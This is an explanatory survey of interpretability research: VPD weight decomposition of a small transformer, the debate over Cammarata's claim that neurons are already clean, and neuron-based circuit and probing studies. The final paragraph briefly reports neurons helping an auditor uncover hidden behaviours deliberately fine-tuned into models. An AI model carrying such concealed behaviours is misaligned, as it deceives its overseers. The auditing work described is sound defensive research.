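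The frequency term discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs that occur on different inputs. Such sharing is sometimes possible because the sum of the two jobs' matrices still reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Suppose the shared subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 16 places in a batch of text. The importance term is 16 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each, so it doesn't favor separating them. The frequency term multiplies a subcomponent's total importance S by log₂(1 + S). That gives 16 × log₂ 17, about 65, for the shared subcomponent, but only 2 × 8 × log₂ 9, about 51, for two that cover 8 places each.

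Some of their decompositions did seem to have this fault, with a few subcomponents appearing to do one job when the activation aligned positively with v_c and an unrelated job when it aligned negatively. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this term, or any of the others, is the best choice. VPD therefore still depends on a hand-designed training objective, as SAEs do.

### What VPD found in a small language model

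Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters and applied VPD to its 24 weight matrices. They left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of the parameters, so the decomposition covers about 28 million. The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end of training. On average the model needed about 2% of the live subcomponents (205) for each token.

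How well these subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest. The table gives the loss and the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss. Only the first row includes Δ.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
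| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The best masked result, 27%, is inflated because the random fractions leave about half of the supposedly unneeded machinery in place. The 205 needed subcomponents on their own recover 12%. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8 to 27% with the 10% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 with an autoencoder at a single layer, and note that VPD replaces every layer. They also warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently. I would not draw much from it, because a four-layer model and GPT-4 differ in so many other ways.

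VPD handles attention by splitting an attention layer's matrices in the same way as any others. CLTs do not handle attention, so Ameisen and colleagues had to take attention patterns as given. In the small model, one subcomponent of the matrix that forms queries (what to look for in other tokens) responds to certain copula verbs. It interacts with a subcomponent of the matrix that forms keys (what queries are matched against) to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Subcomponents typically span several attention heads, so studying the heads one at a time would reveal only fragments of what a subcomponent does.

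Bushnaq and colleagues report that the subcomponents are about as interpretable as transcoder latents and show less feature splitting. They also used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the weights involved in predicting emotions. Unlike clamping a latent, which changes activations only while someone intervenes, this edit changes the model itself. They present this single edit to a small model as a proof of concept.

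### How far the decomposition holds

VPD only partly meets its own strictest requirement. The table's random multipliers are an easy test, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran longer searches for harmful combinations and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
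| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most about 10.8 from the original. After 160 steps, the predictions are far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but this leaves open how much would be enough. Until that is settled, it is unclear whether a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is unneeded or only appears so in a short search.

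VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends partly on the training objectives. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders and CLTs did at equal sparsity, under three ways of counting active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had learned to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. They still count it in VPD's favour that the transcoders overfitted to their training objective and VPD did not.

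Scale may be the largest open problem. Gemma 2 2B, which much SAE research uses, has nearly 40 times as many parameters as this model. Each step of VPD training also has to search for harmful combinations and run the whole language model on them, so training on a large model could take substantial compute.

### Did researchers give up on neurons too early?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need to decompose anything. He had helped create the view he disputes. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that presented neurons with several unrelated meanings as a puzzle, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. He now thinks that he and most of the field read too much into the evidence for superposition.

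Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases are evidence that the new interpretation wasn't just stretched to fit the original examples.

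He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to related ones during training, and from those to others. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might take these for an arbitrary mixture.

The vision experiments are a more direct test. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead they had broader ones, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. This is good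 evidence about one family of image models, but weaker evidence about language models, where the case for superposition has always rested on other findings.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The Hindustan Times reports that he also returned to GPT-2 XL, whose 307,200 neurons he had studied at OpenAI. He could interpret 1.7% of them in 2023, and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

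### What the percentages compare

The blog thezvi, which calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and rely on different tools and definitions of success. Comparing the GPT-2 XL figures holds the model fixed, and with 500 neurons the sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points. But the 2023 project scored how well a written description predicted a neuron's activations, while the new estimate depends on a judgement about whether the activations share one main function.

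Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation one still examines and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him. He says the overall score is not very important and that he restored it only because early readers felt lost without one. Counting each pole separately should also raise the share, since a neuron that responds to one thing at each pole then counts as two clean poles.

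Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a similar criticism. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but not a significant update, thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and still saw several of its examples as polysemantic. The Hindustan Times reports his more basic worry, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. SAE latents have the same weakness, since the latent for "starts with S" also looked clean until someone checked where it failed to fire.

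Earlier evidence is mixed. On SAEBench's automated interpretability test, the latents in Gemma Scope scored far higher than MLP neurons, though Cammarata would probably attribute some of the gap to the tools. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained probes on small sets of neurons and found clear cases of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a neuron's activations into separate meanings, such as causation in one group of passages and the use of prepositions in another. The 90% depends on judgments such as whether these two groups count as one job or two.

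Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, superposition would remain in the residual stream. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 12,288 MLP neurons writing to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. SAEs on the residual stream are meant to separate these overlapping directions, whereas Cammarata's estimates concern the neurons before their outputs mix.

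### Testing neurons by prediction

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgement. It tested whether the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, are sparse and whether descriptions of them make correct predictions.

To test sparsity, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest. In the small model above, a 2.9% rise in loss would fall between the rows for 82% and 27% of pretraining compute recovered, so the effect may be larger than "modest" suggests, although the two models are very different.

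They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, then replaced its activations with the predicted values, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

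The simulation result is the most informative, because the test covers both the strength of each activation and its effect on the model. Random text is an easy comparison, as it was in SAEBench. Tigges and colleagues' claim is narrower than the essay's title. They say some neurons are polysemantic and that neurons' influence comes mostly from their strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They sort a neuron's activity into modes, groups of activations that play the same role in the surrounding circuit, and find that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest.

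The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still well above the 7.8% for Qwen's experts. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction means reading all of those neurons, so larger models become harder to read in this respect even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

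Sparse dictionaries were meant to help with this. Qwen's 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, compared with an L0 of 50 to 100 in most open SAE suites. But neurons need no further training, and using them introduces no reconstruction error unless some are left out.

### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers study a neuron's output as well as the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to read the words that each neuron promotes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have only the answer in common, and an automatic description based on inputs doesn't mention "John".

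They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model, which should make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model state a fact wrongly, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

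Attention makes neuron circuits harder to trace because the weight one token gives another depends on a total over all the earlier tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) avoids this problem for certain heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend little on the tokens' content, which keeps the total nearly constant. With the total fixed at its value on a sample text, each head becomes a nearly linear summary of the surrounding words. Combining several of these heads revealed first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

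The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* looks for small groups of neurons that control a model's answer. It ranks neurons by multiplying the change in each one's activation by the gradient of the output, then intervenes on the candidates to check them. The ranking finds good candidates but overestimates the effect of large changes, and gradient estimates had caused similar errors in APD. The neurons it found often have roles such as choosing an answer or suppressing generic words, rather than meanings that fit a short label. The post tested only one base model and a few kinds of prompt.

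In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. They chose the neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled data. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. SAE probes also tend to do less well than such classifiers. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been deliberately fine-tuned into models.
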